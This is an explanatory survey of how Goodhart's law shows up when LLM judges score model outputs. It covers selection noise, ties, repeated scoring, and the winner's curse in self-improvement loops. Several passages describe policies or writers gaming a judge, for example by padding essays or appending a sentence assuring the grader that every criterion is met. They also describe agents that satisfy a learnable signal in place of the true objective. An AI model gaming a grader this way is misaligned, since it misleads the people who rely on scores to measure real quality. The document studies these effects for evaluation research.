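# Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects in LLM judges

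## Language-model judges and the four ways an optimized measure fails

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares texts, usually the outputs of other language models. Zheng and colleagues (2023) argue for using one in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, fixed rules can hardly assess a free-form answer, and older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work badly on open-ended questions.

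Developers use an LLM judge's score to select the highest-scoring answer, or they train a model until its answers score higher. Both uses make the score a target, and Goodhart's law, in its popular wording, says that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's original version, in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, described statistical regularities that collapse once somebody relies on them for control. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that the law covers at least four separate mechanisms, which he named regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can occur with an LLM judge. Which of them causes harm depends on how hard, and in what way, somebody optimizes for the score.

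### What a judge takes in and returns

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents the judging step as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the C's are the candidate texts and R is the result. The judgment is pointwise with one candidate, pairwise with two, and listwise with more. R can be a score for every candidate, a ranking, or a selection of the best.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a template for a typical pointwise prompt, which asks the judge to write out its reasoning and then rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. If the only question is whether an answer is correct, developers can ask for a yes or a no, which is in effect a score with two values. The judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that get a yes.

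In pairwise judging, the judge decides which of two answers is better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints the pairwise prompt from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions. Under this prompt, the judge must compare the answers, explain briefly, disregard their order and length, and finish with A, B or a tie. Even with the instruction about order, swapping the answers can change the verdict. The usual fix, which Zheng's group proposed and Li and colleagues describe, is to have the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order, and to count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

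Neither pairwise comparison nor single-answer scoring is better for every purpose. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so comparing them all soon becomes impractical. Single scores avoid this, but Zheng and colleagues warn that they may miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes. The two formats can also give contradictory results. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) points out that a judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4 but not prefer A when it sees them side by side. A judge's pairwise preferences can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which leaves no best answer for an optimizer to find.

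Besides the candidates, the prompt may contain a rubric (a list of criteria, sometimes with points attached), a few graded examples, or a reference answer. According to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a good reference answer gives the judge a target for correctness and coverage, makes its verdicts less variable, and discourages it from preferring long or irrelevant text. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) studies a demanding case in which the judge uses both a rubric and a reference answer to grade one student's mathematics solution, and has to notice missing steps and award partial credit. A reference-free judge sees the question and the answer but has no correct answer to compare with. Essays and advice often have to be judged this way.

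An LLM judge and a reward model with a numerical output head both score answers, but they work differently. Lambert describes how developers build such a reward model by adding a small linear layer to a language model. The layer turns the model's internal state at the answer's last token (a word or word fragment) into a single number r. Developers then train the model on pairs of answers of which people preferred one, assuming that the probability of preferring answer i to answer j is σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This formula depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a single score has no meaning by itself. An LLM judge's score at least refers to a scale that somebody described in words. The judge also needs no preference data, and its owner can change the standard by editing the prompt.

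Generative reward models, which developers train to write a critique and then a score, fall between prompted judges and scalar reward models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) covers both kinds of reward model; its generative version failed when training started from an ordinary instruction-following model and worked only from one that already reasoned before responding. *RightDiff* (2026) also treats prompted judges, scalar reward models and generative reward models as separate families. The distinction affects which evidence applies to a given judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality falls while the score still rises, a stage known as overoptimization, but its scores came from trained reward models, so applying such findings to a prompted judge requires a further argument.

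### How the score gets optimized

Let J be the judge's score and V the true quality it is supposed to track, such as the correctness of a proof or the usefulness of an answer to its reader. J is a proxy for V. Since V is rarely observable, experimenters use a reference measure in its place, such as an answer key, human labels or a stronger judge.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference V − J the proxy gap, and call a proxy misspecified when it doesn't rank outputs in the same order as true quality would. A judge that gives every essay two points too many has a large gap but still picks the right winner. Rankings can go wrong when the gap varies from one output to the next. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of a course on the subject, distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on fresh examples of the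 same task, while an overoptimized model keeps improving on the proxy, even on fresh examples, although the proxy no longer tracks the goal.

The model whose outputs the judge scores is the policy. The simplest way to push J up is best-of-n: sample n answers to one prompt from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. The policy itself stays as it was, but the answers that come out follow a new distribution, and the usual measure of how far it has moved is the KL divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the standard formula is

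KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

and it takes only a few lines to derive. Rank all the policy's possible answers by score, and let u be the share of them that score no higher than a given answer. For one random answer u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because all n draws must fall below a value for the maximum to do so. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and that last average is −1/n.

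The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64, and 5.91 for n = 1000. Keeping only outputs from a subset that has probability p under the policy moves the distribution by log(1/p) nats, so best-of-64 is about as selective as accepting only the top 4% of answers, and best-of-1000 as accepting only the top 0.3%.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, for which the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when the n samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice, which is true of essays but not of multiple-choice answers. Judges that score in whole numbers also limit the divergence,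 because they produce ties. If a judge gives its top score to one draft in five and ties are broken at random, best-of-n can at most restrict the output to that fifth, so the divergence cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats, however many samples are drawn.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives each an advantage equal to its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while a penalty described in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) limits the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy. The score can come directly from an LLM judge. In one of the training runs in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*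 (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini graded each response on a scale of ordered ratings, and a linear formula converted the grade into the reward.

Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling can. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 article by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, estimates that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach a KL divergence of 10 nats from the original model. Reinforcement learning runs on summarization typically reached that distance before true quality began to drop. At small distances, however, best-of-n produces more improvement per nat.

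The remaining methods do not change the policy's weights. In prompt optimization, a person or a program rewrites the policy's instructions and keeps the wording whose outputs score better. In search, the judge scores partial solutions or successive revisions, and the search continues from the most promising one. Self-improving agents, which edit their own instructions or code, combine the two when a judge decides which edits to keep. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) concludes from experiments on such agents that, under enough pressure, an optimizer tends to satisfy a learnable signal instead of the true objective whenever the signal is easier to satisfy. The paper presents this as a practical version of Goodhart's law. Optimization strength is the general term for how strongly any of these methods optimizes, whether measured in samples, training steps, nats or search effort.

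### Selecting outputs and intervening on them

The methods differ in kind as well as strength. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) bases its categories on the difference between selection, such as accepting whatever scores above a threshold, and intervention, such as changing a feature of the outputs to raise their score. Selection is enough to produce the regressional and extremal effects, but the causal effect requires an intervention.

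Best-of-n is pure selection, since the policy writes every draft before the judge scores any of them. Adding a list of sources to every draft because the judge rewards sources is pure intervention, as is prompting the policy to include them.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. In theory, maximizing the average score minus β times the KL divergence has an exact solution, which multiplies each output's old probability by e^(J/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. This is a softer form of selection, because outputs with good scores become more likely but the new policy can't write anything the old one couldn't. In practice, a training step changes weights that all outputs share. A step that favours one long essay about traffic can also lengthen essays about school meals, which the judge has not scored. To that extent, training acts on features, as an intervention does.

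### The four mechanisms in one example

Suppose an editor wants to print an essay on whether cities should close their centres to cars. A policy model writes drafts of about 300 words, and an LLM judge grades each from 1 to 10. V is how well an essay informs and persuades a reader. Before relying on the judge, the editor graded 200 ordinary drafts by hand and found that the judge's scores mostly agreed with the hand grades.

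**Regressional.** Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) models the judge's score as J = V + X, where V is the draft's true quality and X is noise. A draft with a very high score probably has high quality, but probably also has noise that raised its score. The editor who picks the top-scoring draft of 64, with a score of 9, should therefore expect an essay somewhat worse than a 9. Manheim and Garrabrant assume that X is normally distributed and stress that the effect occurs even when the judge is unbiased and is unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is the mildest of the four effects because, if nothing else is wrong, the top-scoring draft is still the best choice, and the editor's only mistake is to expect too much of it.

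**Extremal.** Outputs with extreme scores may come from a region where the agreement seen in ordinary outputs no longer holds. *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates this with height and basketball. Tall people tend to play better, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant also gives a geometric version, in which J and V follow a correlated normal distribution with every point outside a large circle around the origin removed. Picking the highest J out of a few points gives good values of both, but picking it out of an enormous number leads to the edge of the circle, where J is at its maximum and V is close to zero. More selection eventually makes the result worse, which never happens in the regressional model with normal noise.

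Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal effects by the reason the agreement fails. In model insufficiency, the measure relies on a simplification that is accurate enough in the range where somebody checked it. Among the editor's 200 drafts, those with three examples were better than those with one, so a judge that rewards every additional example agrees with the editor on those drafts. Strong selection on the judge's scores then produces a draft with fifteen examples and no argument. The relationship between examples and quality is curved, and the ordinary drafts covered only its rising part.

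In a change of regime, the relationship between J and V changes above some threshold score a. The formal model is V = J + x for scores up to a, and V = J + y above it. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand. For the essays, imagine that the judge bases every score up to 8 on the argument, but gives nearly all its 10s to drafts that reproduce a famous published essay, which it recognizes and rates on its reputation. The pattern the editor learned from the lower scores would not hold for the 10s, however well the editor had learned it.

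**Causal Goodhart** occurs when V and J are correlated because V causes J, or because something else causes both, and somebody raises J without changing V. Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he couldn't think of a good AI example, because most AI systems did not act in the kind of environment where the problem arises. The editor's judge is an example. Well-argued drafts tend to cite sources, because their arguments rest on some, and the judge gives credit for citations. If the editor tells the policy to put four citations into every draft, scores go up but the arguments don't improve.

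That example is an intermediary intervention, in which someone sets a variable on the path from quality to score. Afterwards the variable carries no information about quality. A shared-cause intervention acts on something that influences both quality and score. Suppose fluent drafts are both more pleasant to read and easier for the judge to follow, and the editor switches to a policy that always produces fluent drafts. Quality may well improve. But fluency was a large part of why score and quality agreed, so once it stops varying, they agree less among the new drafts, and further selection by score achieves less. Metric manipulation sets the score directly, as when an editor rewrites the rubric until every draft gets at least an 8 without changing the essays.

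The causal Goodhart effect does not occur when a person only selects by score. Manheim and Garrabrant work through cases in which the person misunderstands why score and quality are correlated but only chooses by score, and the resulting errors are regressional or extremal.

**Adversarial Goodhart**, the last mechanism, requires a second party. In Garrabrant's model, an agent has a goal W that competes with V for shared resources. If the agent knows that somebody optimizes J as a stand-in for V, it has an incentive to make high values of J coincide with high values of W. Suppose the editor accepts drafts from outside writers, one of whom wants a car-sharing company mentioned in print. The essay has 300 words, so mentioning the company leaves fewer words for the argument.

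Manheim and Garrabrant call it adversarial misalignment when the agent already has such a goal and exploits a choice that the other party is going to make anyway. In their simple model, the editor's score is the editor's goal plus noise X, and the writer picks drafts by the product of the writer's own goal and X. The writer therefore mentions the company in drafts that the judge happens to overrate. If X is zero on average, this product is uncorrelated with the writer's goal across all possible drafts. Among the drafts that pass the editor's threshold, however, X is mostly positive, so the correlation is positive too, and the editor's own selection gets the advertisement published.

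In a cobra effect, the editor creates the incentive by paying writers according to the judge's score, so their goal becomes their old goal plus J. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. In the normal cobra effect, a writer adds something the editor had not considered that raises the score, such as a closing sentence assuring the grader that the essay meets every criterion. In the non-causal version, a writer produces fifty drafts, scores them with a copy of the judge and submits the highest-scoring one unchanged. As a result, most of the submissions already have scores inflated by luck before the editor starts to choose.

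A policy trained against a judge is in much the same position as the paid writer, because its developer has made the score its objective. Whether that makes it an adversary depends partly on the definition, and the essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* calls the adversarial category too broad to be very useful.

The four effects often occur together. One flaw in a judge can cause several of them, depending on how the essays are selected or written. For example, a judge might slightly overrate long essays. If the editor picks the best of four drafts, this preference acts as another source of noise, and the effect is regressional. If the editor picks from a million drafts, the winner may be a 3,000-word essay unlike anything in the original check, which is an extremal effect. Instructing the writer to write longer essays makes the effect causal, and a writer who pads an essay for money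 produces a cobra effect.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | A sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also chooses the judge's lucky errors | The winner's score drops when an independent judge grades it, though it still beats the average draft |
| Extremal | Optimization reaches outputs for which nobody has checked the judge, and there the agreement between score and quality fails | Score and quality agree over the ordinary range and stop agreeing, or move in opposite directions, among the top scores |
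| Causal | Someone adds or changes a feature that used to accompany quality without producing it | The feature predicts quality in untouched drafts, but adding it to a draft raises only the score |
| Adversarial | A writer or policy with a goal other than true quality shapes its outputs around the judge | Winning outputs contain material that affects the judge and does nothing for a reader, or that serves the writer's own purpose |

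## Regressional effects: choosing the best-scored answer also selects the judge's errors

The editor's top-scoring draft tends to fall further short of its score when more of the variation in the judge's scores comes from error and less from real differences between drafts.

### How much of a high score is luck

Take Garrabrant's model again, J = V + Z, where J is the judge's score, V is the draft's quality, and Z is the judge's error. Suppose that V and Z are independent and normally distributed, that V has mean μ, and that Z has mean zero. The judge is then unbiased, in the sense that its scores for drafts of quality 7 average 7. But the editor knows a draft's score and wants to estimate its quality, which means averaging V over all drafts that received the same score.

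Define λ = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z)), the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. The covariance of V − λJ with J is Var(V) − λ(Var(V) + Var(Z)), which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so V − λJ has the same mean, μ − λμ, whatever the score is. Adding λj gives the expected quality of a draft with score j:

E[V | J = j] = μ + λ(j − μ)

If drafts average 6, and quality and the judge's error have equal variance, then λ is one half. A draft that scores 9 then has an expected quality of 7.5, so on average half of its three-point lead over the average draft is due to error. In this model λ equals the squared correlation between J and V, so even a judge whose scores correlate with quality at 0.71 has a λ of only about one half.

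*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) equates this effect with the optimizer's curse from decision theory. Even if the estimate for each option is unbiased, the estimate for the option picked because it scored highest is too high on average. The formula needs no correction for the number of drafts. If the drafts are independent, the other drafts' scores carry no information about the winner's quality, so a winner that scored 9 has an expected quality of 7.5 whether it beat one other draft or a thousand. A larger pool only makes a winning score of 9 more likely.

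The same reasoning shows how much best-of-n can achieve. If we measure the quality and score of each answer to a prompt in standard deviations from their means, and the correlation between them is ρ, then an answer's expected quality is ρ times its score. The answer with the highest score therefore has an expected quality of ρ times the expected maximum of n scores. A perfect judge would achieve the expected maximum of n qualities, which is the same as the expected maximum of n scores because the standardized scores and qualities have the same normal distribution. Selecting with the real judge therefore achieves a share ρ of the possible gain. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives this result and calls the share "recovery".

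Recovery in this model does not depend on n. The expected maximum is about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. A judge with ρ = 0.27 therefore improves on a random answer by 0.28 standard deviations with best-of-4 and by 0.48 with best-of-16, which in both cases is 27% of the possible gain. More samples keep helping, but they can eventually do harm if the errors are not normal.

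### Agreement across prompts and within them

Best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, so ρ has to be the within-prompt correlation. Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a whole dataset, and that correlation can be much higher because it also reflects differences between prompts. For example, if every model answers a prompt poorly, a judge that gives all the answers low scores agrees with the reference measure, but this agreement doesn't help choose among them.

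Landesberg measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four serious answers: two from the same version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, one from that model with different system instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. The August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100 without explaining its scores. The reference measure was a score between 0 and 1 that came with the dataset.

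The correlation was 0.47 globally but 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Picking the answer that GPT-5 scored highest recovered 21.0% of the possible gain (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). GPT-5's top-scored answer was the best one for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random choice among four.

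Landesberg then ran five other judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

In every row, recovery is within about six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation, so the normal model predicts recovery fairly well here even though none of its assumptions holds exactly. It was less accurate on 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, where the within-prompt correlation was 0.63 but recovery was 86.7%. It also did worse in a pilot where one model wrote all four answers to each prompt, which is how developers usually apply best-of-n: the correlation was 0.29 but recovery was 2.2%. The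 pilot had only 24 prompts, too few to trust the recovery figure, but the result is still a reason to measure recovery directly.

The choice of test answers also affects a judge's measured performance. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer for each prompt, GPT-5's global correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, although the model had become no better at telling good answers apart.

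### Ties, finer scores and pairwise verdicts

With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, GPT-5 should have recovered 27% of the possible gain under the normal model, six percentage points more than it did. Landesberg attributes much of the shortfall to ties, and also cites errors that may not be normal or may vary with quality. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. Two answers to the same prompt received the same score in 66.5% of comparisons, and at least two answers shared the top score for 99% of prompts, so the selection among them was random. If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and all get the same score, the expected quality of the selected answer is 0.74.

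A slightly more general formula shows how ties lower recovery. If expected quality still rises linearly with the score, then whatever the distributions, recovery is the within-prompt correlation multiplied by a ratio. The ratio is the top score's distance above the prompt's average, in standard deviations of the judge's scores, divided by the same quantity for the reference scores. With scores of 85, 85, 85 and 65, the top score is only 0.58 standard deviations above the average, about half the typical figure for four normal draws. Such scores correctly separate the worst answer from the rest, which raises the judge's correlation with quality, but they provide no basis for choosing among the other three.

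The loss from ties is probably larger than six points, because Landesberg computed the 0.27 correlation from scores that already contained the ties. A finer score from the same model might have correlated better with quality.

The number of available scores is a smaller part of the problem. In Landesberg's simulation, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels reduced recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, but rounding to 5 levels reduced it to 40.8%. A judge that scored each answer independently and used 20 scores equally often would tie on 5% of pairs. GPT-5 tied so often because it gave similar answers the same few scores.

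One remedy is to use the probabilities the model assigns to each possible score, instead of only the score it prints. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, average the possible scores, weighted by these probabilities. If the model assigns a probability of 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the answer gets 4.4. They tested this on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Ordinary scores tied in 26.7% of comparisons between a successful and a failed attempt, and averaged scores never tied.

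Their database example shows how much breaking ties can help. In 100 evaluations on a scale from 1 to 5, the ordinary judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times, so with random tie-breaking it would have chosen correctly about 56 times. The averaged score chose correctly 69 times on that scale and 77 times on a 20-point scale. It also chose the wrong attempt 31 and 23 times, respectively, whereas the ordinary judge never preferred the wrong attempt.

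Even refined scoring misses most of the possible gain. The full method of Kwok and colleagues combined averaged scores with eight repeated evaluations, three separate criteria and a tournament of comparisons. Selecting among five attempts this way raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5%, which is 38% of the gain a perfect selector would have achieved by reaching 92.1%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the success rate rose from 76.1% to 78.2%, which is 25% of the gain from a perfect selector's 84.4%.

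Pairwise judging is the other way to avoid ties. Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers side by side, then compared the verdicts with its separate scores for the same answers. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores had tied although the reference measure preferred one answer. When GPT-5 judged these pairs side by side, it chose a winner in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time. Evidently, it could often tell which answer was better even when it had scored them equally.

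This comparison flatters pairwise judging somewhat. Of the 7,000 pairs, 500 included a deliberately unhelpful answer, and GPT-5 got nearly all of those right. The task was also to choose between two answers, and the advantage did not carry over when Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four answers:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery from separate scores | Recovery from all six comparisons |
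|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Pairwise judging did worse with both models and used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far from the main study's 21.0% that 40 prompts are too few to be conclusive. But the results are reason enough not to assume that a gain on pairs will hold in a larger pool.

Choosing the best answer from a larger pool is harder. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges for AI research agents, judges were less accurate when a verified run had to outscore four to seven flawed alternatives together than when it faced one alternative at a time. Some decline is inevitable, because each additional flawed run is another chance for a scoring error to put a flawed run on top.

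A pairwise verdict can also look more decisive than it is. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small, older OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. When the models scored the answers separately, the average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. When asked to compare the answers directly, the models often named a winner anyway, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. Such verdicts do little harm in best-of-n, where the alternative is to break the tie at random, but they mislead a reader who takes a single verdict as evidence that one answer is better.

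### Errors that averaging removes and errors that it keeps

Part of a judge's error changes when the judge scores the same answer again, and part of it comes back every time. Write Z = B + ε, where B is the judge's fixed error about a given answer and ε is the variation between repeats. The average of K scores has an error variance of

Var(B) + Var(ε)/K

so repetition can remove ε but leaves B as it was. If a judge always overrates a certain essay because of a fashionable quotation, its hundredth score will be as inflated as its first.

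Verdicts still vary between repeats when developers set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) gave four judges identical inputs ten times at that setting. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, two verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same item disagreed 4.9% of the time. The rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On items where Gemini changed its verdict at least once, about 40% of the pairs of verdicts disagreed. These items are close calls, which best-of-n often has to decide. Ayyagari suspects technical causes, such as how servers process requests in batches, but did not isolate them.

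A judge can score consistently and still be wrong if it repeats the same mistake. Having several judges score the same answers repeatedly can partly separate these stable errors from those that vary between repeats. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian school essays three times each and divided the variance of the scores into components. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 56.7%. Each judge's stable tendency to score particular essays higher or lower than other judges did, apart from its general strictness, accounted for 14.3%, and variation between repeats for 7.8%. General strictness accounted for 16.7%, but it doesn't affect which essay scores highest.

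These components imply that repeated scoring would help the average judge in that panel only a little. If the differences between essays reflect quality, λ for one score would be 56.7 / (56.7 + 14.3 + 7.8), or 0.72. Averaging three repeats would raise it to 0.77, and no number of repeats could raise it above 0.80.

Even those figures are too favourable, because the 56.7% includes every mistake that all 12 judges share. The judges' scores correlated with human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56, partly because the human scoring was unreliable. Sunkavalli concludes that averaging a judge's repeated scores makes them more stable but not more accurate. On three of four sets of English essays, a second human's scores were closer to a trained human rater's than even the best judge's averaged scores were.

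Repeated scoring is still worthwhile when it breaks ties or when a judge is erratic. Landesberg found that averaging five scores from the same judge reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29% in a sample of 500, and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. An adaptive version scored every answer once and repeated the scoring only for the top two, if they were close. In a simulation on the same data, it reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 scores per prompt instead of 20.

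The number of repeats needed depends on their purpose. Yagubyan estimated that 11 verdicts give a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict of 50, though the verdict a judge gives most often may still be wrong.

Some fixed error comes from the prompt's wording. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeating one scoring instruction measures only the randomness in generating the verdict. An error caused by the wording stays the same in every repeat, so measuring it requires paraphrases of the instruction. In Yagubyan's experiment, a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. Averaging over paraphrases could reduce this part of B, and averaging over several judges could reduce the part specific to one model.

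### The winner's curse in self-improvement loops

Selecting the best of several noisy scores causes more trouble when a system does it repeatedly. In a self-improvement loop, a model keeps an edit to its own instructions if the edited version scores better than the current one. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied loops that produced four rewrites per round. Fixed rules, rather than an LLM judge, marked the answers right or wrong. The noise came from testing each rewrite on a small set of questions, but the mathematics is the same as for a judge's random errors.

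Suppose the true effects of the rewrites are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s. Each measured gain equals the true effect plus an error η, specific to the rewrite, and an error c, shared by all rewrites because they face the same current version on the same questions. With e for the standard deviation of η and κ for the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (1.03 for K = 4), the measured gain of the best-scoring rewrite exceeds its true gain on average by

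(1 − h) · √(s² + e²) · κ + E[c], where h = s² / (s² + e²)

Here h plays the role of λ, and E[c] is zero on fresh questions. Suppose rewrites do 4 percentage points of harm on average, with s = 3 and e = 6. Then h is 0.2, and the best-scoring of four rewrites overstates its gain by 5.5 points on average. Its measured gain averages +2.9 points while its true effect averages −2.6, so the loop would log progress as the system got worse.

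Harmful rewrites are common. Hu and Tang found that the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace.

The formula describes the best-scoring rewrite before the loop decides whether to keep it, and that decision increases the overstatement. If a single rewrite lowers performance by one standard deviation of the noise, the loop accepts it only when the error is large enough to outweigh the drop, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53 standard deviations, so the rewrite appears to improve performance by about half a standard deviation.

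An obvious response is to require a measured gain above some positive threshold. If the noise is independent across rewrites and the loop's owner knows μ, s and e, the owner maximizes the expected improvement in a single round by accepting the best rewrite only if its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s². In the example this threshold is 16 points. Accepting any positive gain is optimal only when rewrites neither help nor harm on average.

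Hu and Tang compared three stricter rules with simple acceptance in a pre-registered experiment, using four combinations of model and task with eight runs each. The first rule estimated the best threshold from a pilot study, the second chose a rewrite on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half, and the third required a statistically significant gain. None reliably improved the final result. With 16 test questions, the pilot-based rule ended 2.1 points below simple acceptance on average and the confirmation rule 1.6 points below, differences that could be due to chance. The significance test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points on a question-classification task because it rejected too many useful rewrites.

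The threshold formula assumes new questions in every round, but these loops reused the same ones. Hu and Tang suggest that reuse may make simple acceptance stricter than it looks, because a version that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score on those questions and later versions have to beat that score. This might block both harmful and useful changes, but the experiment did not isolate the effect.

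Using more selection questions reduced the overstatement much more clearly. At the end of the runs with simple acceptance, the score on the selection questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unused questions when there were 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256.

### Estimating how good the winner is

Shrinkage, which means pulling a score toward the average as the regression formula prescribes, corrects the expectation without any new measurement. It requires the slope for predicting quality from the score. Landesberg reports a slope of 0.180, but it runs the other way: if one answer to a prompt is 10 points better than another by the reference measure, GPT-5 scores it 1.8 points higher on average. The product of the two slopes is the squared correlation, so the slope that an editor needs is

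0.267² / 0.180 ≈ 0.40

On the 100-point scale used for both measures, an answer that the judge scores 10 points above the average for its prompt is therefore likely to be about 4 points above average on the reference measure.

Using the squared correlation as the slope would have given 0.07, which is far too small here. The squared correlation is the right slope only if J = V + Z, so that one more point of quality adds one point to the score. GPT-5's scores differed less than the quality of the answers did, so a correct estimate has to scale the score differences up before allowing for error.

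Multiplying every score by 0.40 doesn't change the order of the answers, so this kind of shrinkage can't improve the choice. Neither can any other recalibration that preserves the order. When Landesberg recalibrated five judges in this way, their global correlations rose by about 23% on average, but their recovery barely changed.

Shrinkage can change the winner if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose drafts average 6, one draft has a single score of 9 with λ = 0.5, and another averages 8.7 over several scores with λ = 0.8. The expected qualities are 7.5 and 8.2, so the editor should print the second. Demski and Garrabrant give a more extreme case, where quality has a variance of 1 and the error is always +10 or −10. A score of 11.2 then almost certainly means a quality of 1.2, and a score of −8.5 a quality of 1.5, so the option with the lower score is better. They warn that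 such estimates are only as accurate as the assumptions about how quality and error are distributed.

A fresh measurement of the winner avoids those assumptions. It gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality if its error averages zero and is independent of the errors that affected the selection. A second score from the same judge meets this condition only for the random part ε. The fixed part B helped the answer win and will inflate the new score too, so the editor needs a human grader or some other measure that doesn't share the judge's mistakes. The editor also must not use the new measurement to choose the winner. If the editor regrades the top ten drafts and prints the one with the highest new score, the new errors help determine which draft wins, and its score will again tend to be too high.

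Hu and Tang tried both corrections on their loops. Over 151 runs with 16 selection questions, shrinking each accepted gain removed most of the average overstatement, but estimates for particular combinations of model and task were still off by −8.5 to +5.8 points. For the fresh measurement, they tested the original and final instructions on 64 questions not used in selection. This took a tenth as much testing as the loop itself and removed the average bias. The typical error of a reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the gains. Detecting an improvement of a few points would take several hundred fresh questions.

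## When further selection lowers quality

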